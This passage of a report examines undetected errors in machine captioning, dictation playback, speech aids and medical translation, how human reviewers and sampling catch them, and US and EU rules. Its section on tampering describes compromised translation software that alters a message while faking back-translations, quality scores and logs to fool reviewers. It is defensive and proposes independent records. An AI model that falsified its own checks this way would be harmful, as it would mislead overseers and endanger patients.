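The rules on quality have moved more slowly. The FCC's *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021) proposed standards for accuracy and delay, but no standard for either was in force when MITRE's group reported in June 2024. Most of the group's voting members supported measuring delay, measuring word error rate until researchers find something better, and surveying users about punctuation and background sounds. The voting members agreed unanimously that captions good enough to put callers on an equal footing with hearing people may not be achievable yet.

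The FCC has approved automatic captioning services one company at a time. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2021) let ClearCaptions collect payment for automatically captioned calls while the regulator was still verifying how well the service worked in practice. In a later proposal, *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026), the FCC cites its own testing laboratory and says that automatic captions often approach or surpass the accuracy of human ones. That may well be true on average, but an average doesn't show how many of the remaining errors the caller can't detect, and a person and a recogniser tend to make different mistakes.

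Three organisations for deaf and hard-of-hearing people petitioned the FCC in May 2024. Rolka Loube's *FCC Seeks Comment on a Petition to Require a Communications Assistant Option* lists their requests:

1. Callers should be able to switch to a human assistant at any point in a call.
2. The FCC should approve no more automatic-only companies until it has dealt with the petition.
3. The FCC should finish its quality standards and apply them equally to every technology.

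Companies disagreed about the petition. Communications Daily's *IP CTS Providers Disagree on Need for Communications Assistant Mandate Request* (2024) quotes Ultratec and CapTel as arguing that automatic captions can't yet serve every call in real conditions. Opponents pointed out that callers can already choose a company that employs assistants. TLPC's *IP CTS Reply Comment* (2024), which a University of Colorado law clinic wrote for the petitioners, replies that this doesn't help someone whose captions fail mid-call.

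A switch would help a caller whose captions have turned into nonsense, but not one who reads a plausible error such as "I am allergic to penicillin" and has no reason to doubt it. To catch errors of that kind, an assistant has to be on the call already, or the caller has to read important details back to the other person.

### Checking dictation by ear

Someone who dictates a message normally reads it before sending it. A blind person, or someone who is driving, may have to listen to a synthetic voice read it back. She knows what she said and hears the result in her own language, so she can compare the two, but she still misses many errors. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, cite an earlier study in which people without visual cues overlooked more than half of recognition errors. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025), in *Using Confidence Scores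 to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, report that blind participants in that study identified 42% of the errors and sighted participants 38%. The difference wasn't significant, although the blind participants had far more experience with synthetic speech.

Errors are hard to hear because the recogniser tends to confuse words that sound alike, and the synthetic voice then pronounces the wrong one clearly. A listener who expects "I'm not leaving" can easily miss "I'm now leaving". Some errors, such as "flour" for "flower", are inaudible in playback, so only the recipient sees them.

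Nowrin and Vertanen tested whether the recogniser's confidence score could help people notice errors. Their 48 participants, all sighted, each recorded 40 sentences, heard Google's transcription of each one read back once, and said whether it contained an error. Of the four playback versions, one slowed down the whole sentence when its confidence score was low, and another beeped before it.

| Playback | Correct decisions | Time to listen and decide |
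|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.52 seconds |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.43 seconds |
| Slow only when uncertain | 85% | 4.85 seconds |
| Beep when uncertain | 79% | 5.42 seconds |

Slowing only the uncertain sentences improved decisions by 12% in relative terms (85 ÷ 76) compared with slowing every sentence. Its five-point lead over normal speed wasn't statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence against slowing every sentence than for choosing selective slowing over normal speed.

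Part of the benefit may also have come from the slowdown marking which sentences were likely to contain errors. The researchers had set the confidence threshold in a pilot, where it flagged 85% of the sentences with errors and 25% of the correct ones. A participant who called every slowed sentence wrong and every other sentence correct would have been right between 75% and 85% of the time. But the beep carried the same information, and people did no better with it than with normal playback, which suggests that slower speech may also help people hear the words.

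These decisions were only about whether a sentence contained any error. When participants had to locate the errors, they found 49% of them across all versions. They found 62% of missing words, 49% of wrong words and 2% of added words. In one example, "I do recommend your book" came back as "I really do command your book group". Judging by these rates, a listener has about an even chance of finding "command" but will almost never find "really" or "group". Even so, 94% of participants agreed that errors were easy to identify at normal speed, so people who check by ear probably don't realise how much they miss.

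### Machine voices that speak for someone

When people rely on a machine to speak for them, what they can check depends on whether it displays the words first.

| System | Can the user check before it speaks? | Can the user check afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Communication aid with typing or symbols | Yes, on the screen | Yes, by ear |
| Automatic telephone relay for typed messages | The text, but not its pronunciation | Not if she can't hear the call |
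| Brain signals turned into text, then voiced | Yes, if the device waits for approval | Yes, on the screen or by ear |
| Brain signals turned directly into a voice | No | Yes, by ear |
| Accent conversion | No | Only if she can hear the converted voice or a recording |

A person who can't speak may type on a communication aid, or choose letters, words or symbols with her eyes or a switch. The device shows the message and speaks it when she is ready, so she can catch a wrongly predicted word, but checking adds time to a sentence that already takes much longer to compose than to say. Some aids now use a language model to expand a few words into a whole sentence, which saves time but gives her more to check. If she enters "tablets milk no" and the aid offers "I don't want tablets or milk", she may accept it even if it is wrong, because correcting it is slow. Research on communication aids has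 concentrated on speed and offers much less evidence on how often people accept a wrong sentence.

The telephone version is IP Relay, which reads a caller's typed text aloud and shows her the reply as text. Human assistants used to do both jobs. In late 2024 the FCC approved two companies, InnoCaption and Nagish, to run the service without assistants, though T-Mobile still employs them. A deaf caller can't hear the synthetic voice mispronounce a drug name, and she can't check whether the recogniser has transcribed the reply correctly. Organisations for disabled people have questioned how well the automated service works in real calls and asked for performance standards. In a 2026 proposal, the FCC asks whether it should set measures for both the recogniser and the synthetic voice, and whether it should require every company to offer a human assistant.

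Speech neuroprostheses are for people who cannot speak because of paralysis. Implanted electrodes record brain activity while the person tries to talk, and software works out the intended words. Many systems use a language model to choose a likely sentence, so their mistakes can be as fluent as those in machine translation. If the words appear on a screen first, the user can reject a wrong sentence before the voice reads it. Other systems turn the signals straight into sound, so the user can join a conversation at a natural pace but hears a mistake only when everyone else does.

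Researchers usually test these devices by asking the user to say a given sentence and counting the wrong words. In free conversation, nobody else knows what she meant to say, and there is no sound or typed text to compare with the output. Neither a nurse at the bedside nor someone reviewing a recording later can catch a plausible error, so the user has to object, possibly through the same device. If she can make a simple yes-or-no signal that doesn't depend on the decoder, such as an eye movement, it is a valuable safeguard.

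Accent conversion software changes how a call-centre worker sounds to a customer, with only a slight delay. Both people speak the same language, so either could spot a wrong word by comparing the original speech with the converted version, but the customer hears only the converted voice and the worker normally hears only her own. If the software makes "fifteen" sound like "fifty", the customer hears a clear, confident "fifty". A customer who finds an accent hard to follow also has a reason to ask again, which conversion may remove. Studies of the technology mostly measure how natural the voice sounds, how strong the accent is and how well a recogniser transcribes the result. They provide little evidence about errors that pass unnoticed in real calls. Until there is better evidence, a worker who uses the software should ask customers to repeat amounts and dates back to her, because she hears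 their voices unaltered.

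## What a human overseer can catch, and how

An overseer is a person outside the conversation who is responsible for catching the intermediary's errors, live or afterwards. She needs the source, the output, a command of both languages, and enough time to act on what she finds. Suppose the pharmacist says "You can't take these tablets with milk" and the Spanish translation loses the "no". An overseer who has only the Spanish can't tell that anything is wrong, because the sentence reads normally. If she has both versions but reads only English, she can't check the translation any better than the pharmacist can. If she has both versions and reads both languages but doesn't check them until three days later, she can still telephone the customer, who by then has been taking the tablets with milk for three days.

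The table compares four ways of organising the work.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | Delay | Where attention fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before delivery | Any error in the text | Every message waits | The approver accepts a fluent draft without really checking it |
| Live monitor | Errors she hears in time to correct | None until she interrupts | Serious errors are rare, and each correction distracts her from the next sentence |
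| Respeaker or editor inside the chain | Recognition errors | Some seconds on every sentence | She is too busy to check anything else |
| Review of samples afterwards | Errors that keep recurring | None, but the harm may be done | The work is tedious, and nobody reads most turns |

### Approval before delivery

In this arrangement, the machine produces a draft, and a bilingual person compares it with the source and accepts or corrects it before it reaches the recipient. This suits written messages, such as discharge instructions, better than conversation. If approving each turn takes ten seconds, a 40-turn consultation takes nearly seven minutes longer.

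Long texts need far more time. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish news report that draws on the BBC, describes a study by the Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that uses AI to translate Wikipedia articles. People spent 1,068 hours on 119 articles, or about nine hours each, and changed 27% of the machine's text before publication. Only 5–6% of the errors changed the meaning, so reviewers had to pick out each of those from about 17 others. Some serious errors still got through, and in spring 2026 Wikipedia's editors restricted several of the association's paid translators after finding invented material, including wrong source references, in their AI translations. The association's founder says well under 1% of articles were flagged.

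Checking removes many errors. The review *For the record*, which covers AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are presumably the share of notes with such an error. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. Omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

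But people can also approve a draft with hardly a look. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, primary care doctors in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues reviewed AI-written replies to patients' messages and sent 35–45% of the drafts that contained errors without editing them. 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty messages on average. The drafts were not translations, so the doctors did not even have to compare two languages.

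Professional translators do better but still miss errors. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 of them English medical abstracts and social media posts with machine translations into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as a negated statement or an altered number. Translators who saw suspect words highlighted corrected 16–20% more of these errors than translators who saw plain text. The plain-text group must therefore have left in at least about one error in seven, even though they knew both languages, could see both versions and had no conversation to keep up with.

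Most of the translators who had highlights said these had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. The results suggest that the highlights did help, so an approver is a poor judge of how much she overlooks. With highlights, two thirds of the translators were slower on the medical texts, but two thirds were faster on the social media posts.

Reviewers may also look less carefully when they think someone else has already done the work. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), one group corrected machine translations and a second group reviewed the results. The researchers slipped some uncorrected machine output into the second group's work, and the reviewers changed it less than some of the translations the first group had corrected. That output may simply have been good, but a hospital that adds a second approver shouldn't assume she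 will catch what the first one missed.

Errors in AI translations have become much harder to spot because the text around them now reads naturally, according to Carol Bereuter, a medical translator whom Realtid quotes from the BBC. She found one translation that had turned the Greek letter μ, for "micro", into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too high.

### A monitor who can interrupt

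A live monitor listens to both languages and interrupts or takes over when the machine makes a mistake. She adds no delay to the turns she lets pass. But when the app speaks a sentence aloud, the customer hears any error at the same time as she does, so she can usually only correct it afterwards.

To do that, she has to remember the English sentence, listen to the Spanish one, compare the two and decide whether any difference justifies interrupting before the customer acts on the translation. If the machine translates while the pharmacist is still talking, the monitor also has to follow two voices at once. A screen showing the transcript beside the translation would let her look back, but reading it takes attention away from listening.

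Serious errors are also rare enough to catch her off guard. If one turn in 100 contained a critical error, about two thirds of 40-turn consultations would contain none. Laboratory research on vigilance has found that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half hour. Conference interpreters' attention also tires, so they usually swap every 20 to 30 minutes. There is hardly any direct research on people monitoring machine-translated conversations, so a hospital can't look up what share of errors a monitor will catch or how long her shift should be.

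A person who can monitor a translated conversation could also interpret it herself. Using her as a monitor saves staff only if she covers several conversations at once. If she rotates between four, she hears about a quarter of the turns and can catch at most about a quarter of the errors. A hospital could instead have her join only when called. That would help a patient whose translations have become nonsense, but the parent and the nanny who misunderstood each other about the cashew allergy would never have called.

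### A respeaker inside the chain

A respeaker listens to someone and repeats or rephrases the words in the same language, adding punctuation, for a speech recogniser trained on her own voice. The BBC and other broadcasters use respeaking for live subtitles, and the assistants on American captioned telephone calls worked in much the same way. In a translated conversation, the recogniser's text then goes to the machine translator:

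1. The pharmacist says, "You can't take these tablets with milk."
2. The respeaker says, "You cannot take these tablets with milk, full stop."
3. The recogniser turns the respeaker's voice into text.
4. The machine translates the text into Spanish.

The respeaker makes the negation much harder to mishear by saying "cannot". She can also drop false starts, such as the "sorry" in the Warsaw lecture.

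Korybski, Davitti and colleagues (2022), in *A Semi-Automated Live Interlingual Communication Workflow Featuring Intralingual Respeaking*, compared this method with interpreters accredited by the European Union. They used three English speeches from the European Parliament, 18 minutes in all, and the European Commission's own translation engine. Evaluators deducted 0.25 points for a minor error, 0.5 for a major one and 1 for a critical one:

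accuracy = (number of words − points deducted) ÷ number of words × 100

| Language | Interpreters | Respeaker and machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| French | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Italian | 98.9% | 98.5% |
| Polish | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Spanish | 98.3% | 98.9% |

The errors differ more than these scores do. In a text of 1,000 words, a score of 99% could result from 40 minor errors or ten critical ones. Across all the speeches and languages, the interpreters lost 86.25 points and the respeaking method lost 102. The interpreters left out more, while the machine translator produced more literal wording and grammatical mistakes, most of them minor.

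The comparison favoured respeaking in some ways. The researchers had four professionals respeak the speeches and used the most accurate set, and the evaluators knew which method had produced each text. They also ran the translation afterwards, so the researchers did not measure the delay. A respeaker must hear a phrase before repeating it, so her text probably lags by several seconds, like the broadcasters' captions in the American television test.

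A respeaker checks only what happens before translation. If the machine translates "the right eye" as "the correct eye", she won't know, even if she repeated the English perfectly. She can also introduce errors when she rephrases what she hears, and the pharmacist may not see the result.

An editor who corrects the recogniser's text on screen has similar limits, because she too works on the English and not on the translation. A bilingual respeaker can instead hear English and speak Spanish to the recogniser, which removes the need for a machine translator but requires an interpreter's skills.

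### When the record hides the error

Anyone who reviews a conversation afterwards depends on its record. In many clinics, an AI scribe now listens to the consultation and drafts that record, the clinical note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested how interpreting errors affect the note. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted out five consultations as doctor, patient and interpreter. The interpreter made 20 scripted errors, ten when interpreting the doctor and ten when interpreting the patient or a child's caregiver. In August 2025 the researchers ran the recordings through two commercial scribes and counted the errors that reached the notes.

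| Interpreter's errors | Number | Reached the first scribe's notes | Reached the second scribe's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 55% | 60% |
| In patients' speech | 10 | 80% | 100% |
| In doctors' speech | 10 | 30% | 20% |
| Omissions | 9 | 67% | 78% |
| Substitutions | 7 | 57% | 57% |
| Additions | 4 | 25% | 25% |

In one consultation, the caregiver said a boy's throat itched, the interpreter said it burned, and both notes recorded burning. A reviewer who has only the note can't catch the error, because the note matches what the doctor heard.

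The low rates for doctors' speech are only partly reassuring, because the patient still hears an error that stays out of the note. One doctor told a patient to take two tablets of a painkiller every six hours. The interpreter said every four hours, which raises the daily total from eight tablets to 12. Both notes recorded six hours, so the study correctly counted the error as one that had not reached the note. But the reviewer sees the right dose and has no sign that the patient heard the wrong one. In another case, the interpreter left out a ten-day limit on a steroid cream, and one of the notes included the limit as if the patient knew about it.

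The notes also contained answers to questions nobody had asked the patient. For example, a doctor asked about black stools and bright-red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient had neither. Rabotin and colleagues counted such unsupported denials as errors that had reached the note. Without them, the overall rates fall to 45% and 55%.

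The first scribe sometimes did better than the interpreter. A caregiver said in Spanish that a child wheezed. The interpreter left this out, but the note mentioned it, so the scribe must have drawn on the Spanish. If the note includes a symptom the doctor didn't hear about, she has good reason to ask again.

The percentages are rough because they come from 20 scripted errors and two products. The interpreter was also human, though a note based on a machine's translation could go wrong in the same way. A reviewer needs recordings of both speakers and of everything the intermediary delivered, because even a tidy note can't show what each person heard.

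### What a sample can find

Reviewing recordings adds no delay, and the reviewer can replay a sentence or ask a colleague, but it takes a lot of work. In the European Parliament experiment, evaluators spent about 120 hours, including training, on less than two and a half hours of interpreted and translated speech, with two people assessing each text. A quicker method would be enough for routine checks, but most services could still review only a sample.

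Suppose that a hospital's system handles 10,000 turns in a month and that 100 of them contain a critical error. A reviewer checks a random 5% of the turns and catches 80% of the critical errors in them. (These figures are invented.) On average, she finds:

100 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 errors

Of the 96 errors she doesn't find, 95 are in turns she never sees, so better training could help her find only the one she overlooks. To find half of the errors, she would have to check 62.5% of the turns. She could find more in the same time by choosing turns with low quality scores, but she could no longer use those turns to estimate how common errors are in the rest.

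A random sample is more useful for estimating the error rate. The reviewer found four errors in 500 turns and knows that she catches about 80%, so her estimate is:

4 ÷ (500 × 0.8) = 1%

The estimate is rough because it is based on four errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%, or roughly 30 to 250 critical errors in the month.

A sample without errors also sets a limit. If 1% of turns contained a critical error, the chance of finding none in 300 random turns would be:

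0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

After 300 clean turns, the hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. But 1% of 10,000 turns is 100 critical errors, as many as in the example, so 300 clean turns don't show that the system is safe. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean turns, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean turns.

The 1% limit also assumes that the reviewer misses nothing. If she catches only 80% of the errors, the limit rises to about 1.25%. The hospital can measure her catch rate by planting known errors in the copies she reviews, much as Sarti and colleagues did with their translators. Because a bad microphone or an unusual accent can cause errors throughout a consultation, 300 turns from 300 consultations are better evidence than 300 turns from eight. The hospital should also draw a new sample whenever the supplier updates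 the software, since the old sample came from the previous version.

### Language models as assistant reviewers

A language model could read every turn, which would remove the main weakness of sampling. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) proposes models that flag high-risk translations for journalists, charities and institutions, with people making the final decision. This would work less well if the model stopped finding errors after the first few texts.

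*Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance* (Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska, 2026) tested this in 2025 with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. The researchers had 40 transcripts of people interpreting short English talks into Polish, in which two trained evaluators had marked the errors. They asked ChatGPT to find the omissions and measured how many it found of those the evaluators had marked.

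The first attempts were promising, with the overlap reaching 85% at best when ChatGPT was given full instructions and the texts were pasted into the chat. But when the researchers gave it more texts and told it to repeat the procedure, its answers became shorter and less accurate. It began listing sentences with nothing missing, and in extreme cases the overlap fell below 10%. The average across all 40 transcripts was about 41%. In one transcript, the interpreter had replaced type 2 diabetes with a vague reference to a "risk group", and ChatGPT's output described the health risk as correctly stated.

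The researchers also customised ChatGPT with detailed instructions and marked examples to make what they call an agent. It found 60% of the errors in its first text but did much worse afterwards. The table shows average results for six transcripts on which they tried every method.

| Method | Share of the evaluators' errors found |
|---|---|
| Prompts in the chat | 28% |
| Agent, given whole texts | 19% |
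| Agent, given pairs of sentences | 7% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent, which had to look for every type of error, not only omissions. It skipped sentences, invented others, and usually reported at most one error in a sentence that had several. It found fewer errors when the researchers asked for more detailed explanations, and telling it not to miss any didn't help.

GPT-4o is old, and current models would probably do much better. Part of the decline may also have come from reviewing many texts in one long chat, which a program could avoid by starting a new chat for each one and repeating the full instructions. But the fall in overlap is still a warning for anyone buying such a tool. A hospital that tests a reviewing model on three transcripts learns little about how it will perform on the three-hundredth, so it should keep testing the model with planted errors for as long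 as it uses it.

The human evaluators also missed errors. In a sample of 100 sentences, one evaluator marked 90% of the errors the other had marked, and the other marked 82% of the first's. They settled their differences with an experienced interpreter, but ChatGPT still found some errors they had all missed. A model can therefore be useful as an extra check even if it is too unreliable to use alone. The overseer should judge a passage before reading the model's comments, because in the Covid-19 experiment, a language model's assessments often led people to abandon correct decisions.

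Researchers now also use several models together. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* used a panel of three recent models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to judge Pali translations. The panel was not told which model had produced a translation, and a translation counted as wrong if at least two of the three marked it wrong. A majority vote reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but it will confirm a mistake if all three misinterpret a rare word in the same way.

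A model trained specifically to check translations can have a different weakness, which is raising too many false alarms. *INVAR-Agri* describes a checker trained on a manufacturer's manuals with artificial errors added. It detected most planted errors but missed some changes of unit, which is worrying because writing "milli" for "micro" can do a lot of damage. When the researchers checked its alerts on real Finnish translations, most were false. Tests with planted errors can therefore show that a checker misses things, but not how often its false alarms will waste the overseer's time.

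### Tampering and independent checks

All these errors are accidents, but someone who gains control of the intermediary, for example through a stolen password or a malicious update, could change messages on purpose. The intermediary's checks on itself would be worthless, because the attacker would control them too. Altered software could drop the "no" from the Spanish translation of the pharmacist's warning but show her the back-translation "You can't take these tablets with milk". It could also report a high quality score and save a correct Spanish sentence in the log, so a reviewer who compared the log with the source would find nothing wrong.

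A check can share the weaknesses of the system it checks even without an attacker. *INVAR-Agri* trained a back-translator on the manufacturer's own manuals, and its back-translations hid planted errors, especially in sentences close to the training text.

An independent record is one that the intermediary can't change. In a pharmacy, a separate recorder could capture the pharmacist's voice and the Spanish the customer hears, and a bilingual reviewer could compare the two without relying on the app's log. In a translated chat, the sender's phone could keep what she typed and the recipient's phone could keep what it displayed. That helps only if the intermediary's software doesn't produce both copies. Storage that nobody can edit prevents later changes to a record, but it doesn't stop software from writing a false entry. Recordings of medical conversations also create a privacy risk, so a hospital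 has to decide who may hear them and when to delete them.

A second translation system from another supplier can translate the independent recording and flag turns where its version differs from what the customer heard. An attacker would then have to control both systems to stay hidden. The comparison also catches ordinary errors. If each system makes a critical error in 1% of turns, and the errors are unrelated, both will fail on the same turn only about once in 10,000 turns. In practice they will fail together more often, because some speech, such as a mumbled drug name, is hard for any recogniser. Two products with different names may also use the same translation model or the same cloud account, so the hospital should ask about this before it pays for both.

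Two good translations often differ, so a person has to check the differences. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) compared leading language models' translations from Pali with existing English ones. Extreme differences were a good sign of a major error, but many moderate differences were valid alternatives, and minor errors appeared in both close and distant matches. A system that flags only large differences in wording could easily miss an omitted "not".

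Sampling gives little protection against a deliberate attack. If an attacker changes one turn out of 10,000, a random check of 5% of turns has a 95% chance of missing it, and an attacker who targets a single patient needs to change only one. Running the second system on every turn that contains a dose, a name or a negation is therefore better. The overseer should identify those turns from the independent recording, because compromised software could leave the altered ones off its list. To check a single dose, the pharmacist can also bypass the machine by asking the customer to count out the tablets she plans to take.

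## Rules and practice in hospitals, courts and public services

Whether someone must check a machine translation depends on where people use it and whether the message is written or spoken. An unusually specific rule in American health care requires a human translator to review some machine-translated texts. The European Union will require human oversight of some AI systems in policing, asylum and justice, but many translation tools may be exempt. These requirements are much easier to apply to documents than to conversation.

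### Documents and speech in American health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has written detailed rules under it. The current text, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, treats speech and writing separately. When a patient needs interpreting, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter at no charge. When she needs a written translation, it must use a qualified translator. It may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if at least one of these conditions applies:

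1. The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
2. Accuracy is essential.
3. The source contains complex, technical or non-literal language.

A sheet that tells a patient how many tablets to take clearly meets the second condition. Almost all medical documents would meet at least one of the three, though a notice about visiting hours might not.

HHS once held that a machine-translated document always needed review by a qualified translator, according to Slator, which covers the translation industry. When HHS rewrote the rule in 2024, it declined a request to require review of every machine translation, according to the National Law Review. It also declined to make hospitals tell patients when they use machine translation.

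For speech, the rule requires a hospital to offer a human interpreter. Leaving a translation app at the reception desk doesn't meet this duty, and the rule has no option of using a machine and having someone review its output. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health organisations, describes machine translation as "text based". It defines a qualified interpreter as someone with proven command of both languages who interprets without changes, omissions or additions, preserves the speaker's tone and follows professional ethics.

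Lawyers don't all read the rule this way. The National Law Review calls it unclear whether the rule covers AI interpreting, but treats the review duty as extending to it. The narrower reading fits the wording better, because the review clause refers to an "underlying text" and a translator. But most translation apps turn speech into text before translating it, so a hospital could argue that a spoken sentence is also a text.

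Even if the duty did cover speech, it would be hard to carry out, because a reviewer would have to either delay each turn of the conversation or check it after the patient had heard it. Translated text messages fall between documents and conversation, but they are plainly texts. A clinic that uses machine translation to message a patient about her medicines therefore probably needs a human translator to check each important message, even if the patient expects a quick answer.

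### Checking after an emergency

The HHS letter, which is not binding, allows delayed human review in emergencies. In its example, an emergency medical technician has to treat someone at once and has no other language help. It may be reasonable to use machine translation while someone finds a qualified interpreter, but a qualified human translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. For material that needs no review, HHS says patients should receive a warning that the translation may contain errors.

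The later check depends on a record, so the technician's app would have to save at least both texts, and preferably the audio.

The rule already has a better procedure for human helpers. In an emergency that threatens someone's safety, hospital staff may rely on an unqualified adult, or even a child, until a qualified interpreter arrives and confirms or supplements what the helper said. An interpreter who takes over from a machine could do the same by asking the patient again about allergies, medicines and pain. That would catch errors while the patient is still there, even if the app kept no record.

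Medical practices have objected to the cost of the language rules as a whole. In June 2025 Gilberg, writing for MGMA, an association of medical groups, asked HHS to announce before the 5 July 2025 compliance date that it would not enforce them. The rule's text was still in place in July 2026.

### State laws that require a notice

California and Texas have passed laws on AI in health care that apply to speech as well as writing. They mainly require organisations to tell patients about the AI rather than to check what it produces.

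| Law | Status | Main duty | Who must check the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | In force since January 2025 | Tell patients that AI generated a message about their health, and how to reach a person | Nobody, but a health care provider's review removes the need for a notice |
| California AB 1242 | Not enacted | Would not count machine interpreting as qualified unless a person corrected it first | A person, before delivery |
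| Texas Business and Commerce Code, section 552.051 | In force since January 2026 | Tell patients that their care involves AI | Nobody |

The first law, listed in AGORA as *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)*, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health. A chat must show the notice throughout, and an audio message must include it at the start and the end. Messages about appointments and billing are exempt. The law doesn't mention translation, so it is uncertain whether a doctor's own sentence counts as "generated" by AI once a language model has translated it into Spanish.

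If it does count, California and HHS call for different reviewers. Under AB 3030, a hospital can leave out the notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. A doctor who knows no Spanish meets that requirement but can't check the translation. A professional translator's review doesn't remove the need for the notice unless she is also such a provider. To be safe under both sets of rules, a hospital should keep the notice and have a translator review the text.

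California's AB 1242 would have excluded interpreting by AI from the definition of a qualified interpreter "unless a person reviews and appropriately corrects the interpretation" before it reaches the audience, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 1242*. Requiring this approval before delivery could add several minutes to a consultation. The definition would have applied only to language plans within the state's Health and Human Services Agency, not to every hospital in California. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1242*. The legislature's two-year session ended for most purposes that month, so supporters will probably need a new bill.

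In Texas, a health care provider must tell the patient about the AI no later than the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The attorney general enforces this duty under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. Providers have 60 days to correct a violation, after which the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 if a court considers the violation curable and $80,000 to $200,000 if not. If a provider is found to have broken the law, the provider's state licensing agency can also suspend or revoke the licence or impose a penalty of up to $100,000, but only if the attorney general has recommended further action. A patient can complain but can't sue. A separate Texas law requires practitioners to review AI-generated records, but TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law* describes it as covering AI used for diagnosis, and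 a translation app doesn't diagnose.

Neither the California nor the Texas law specifies what language the notice must be in. A patient who needs a translator may not be able to read a warning in English, and a machine-translated warning could itself contain a mistake. Lim and colleagues' test of labels on translated emails suggests that even a clear notice may not help much. A notice can prompt a patient to ask for an interpreter, but it doesn't help her find errors in the translation, such as a missing "not".

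### When translation is high-risk under EU law

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. It lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, including policing, asylum and the courts. These uses include assessing the reliability of evidence and helping officials examine asylum applications. Translation itself isn't listed, so whether a translation system counts as high-risk depends on what officials use it for.

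The Act also exempts AI that only does preparatory work for an assessment. Its introductory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives "translation of initial documents" as an example, on the grounds that such output has very little effect on the assessment that follows. That is doubtful in an asylum case. If an applicant writes that she could not go to the police and the machine drops the "not", the official may conclude that she had protection in her own country.

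The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow the exemption. A preparatory function would qualify only if it is separate from the high-risk system and its output doesn't materially influence how an individual case is examined. The Commission also treats connected programs as one system. If a translation program passes asylum interviews to software that assesses their credibility, the combined system is high-risk. A program that only translates a letter for an official to read is harder to classify, because the letter may still decide the case.

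Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Under the draft guidelines, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor or preparatory. A company that claims the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system, and must also register the system. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines will remain non-binding even in their final form, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

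The Act requires high-risk systems to be overseen by people who have the necessary competence and can recognise the system's limits and override it. For a machine translation system, that should mean someone who knows both languages, not an asylum official who reads only the translation.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the EU has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include policing, asylum and justice. Translating an ordinary conversation between a doctor and a patient isn't a listed use, so an app that does this is probably not high-risk unless it counts as a medical device. Separate transparency duties cover chatbots and AI-generated audio and text, so the company behind the app may still have to label its synthetic voice.

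Courts also have older rules written for human interpreters. In cases brought by the US government, federal judges must use a certified interpreter if one is reasonably available, and otherwise another qualified one. A party can also ask the judge to have the proceedings recorded. A 2010 EU directive gives suspects who don't speak the language of a criminal case a right to interpretation, and lets them complain if its quality is too poor for a fair trial. A suspect who hears fluent but wrong sentences has no reason to complain, so a recording of both languages would be even more valuable if a court ever let a machine interpret.

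### A car search in Kansas

In three documented cases, officials acted on a machine translation, or received one in a case file, before anyone who knew both languages had checked it. The first began in 2017, when a police officer in Kansas used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search the car for drugs. The driver appeared to agree, and the officer found drugs.

The Spanish question seems to have been "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which asks whether the officer can look for the car. Asking to search inside it calls for a different verb from "buscar", such as "registrar". Someone standing beside his own car might guess what the officer meant, but he might also say yes without realising that he was giving up a right.

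In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal judge excluded drugs from evidence after an officer had relied on a translation app to communicate with a driver. Slate, which describes the case as "thrown out of court," reports that the driver had not fully understood what he was agreeing to. Professional interpreters explained the problem with the translation at a hearing. The government argued that the officer had relied on the app in good faith, but the judge rejected this as a reason to admit the evidence, partly because officers had more reliable ways to get a translation.

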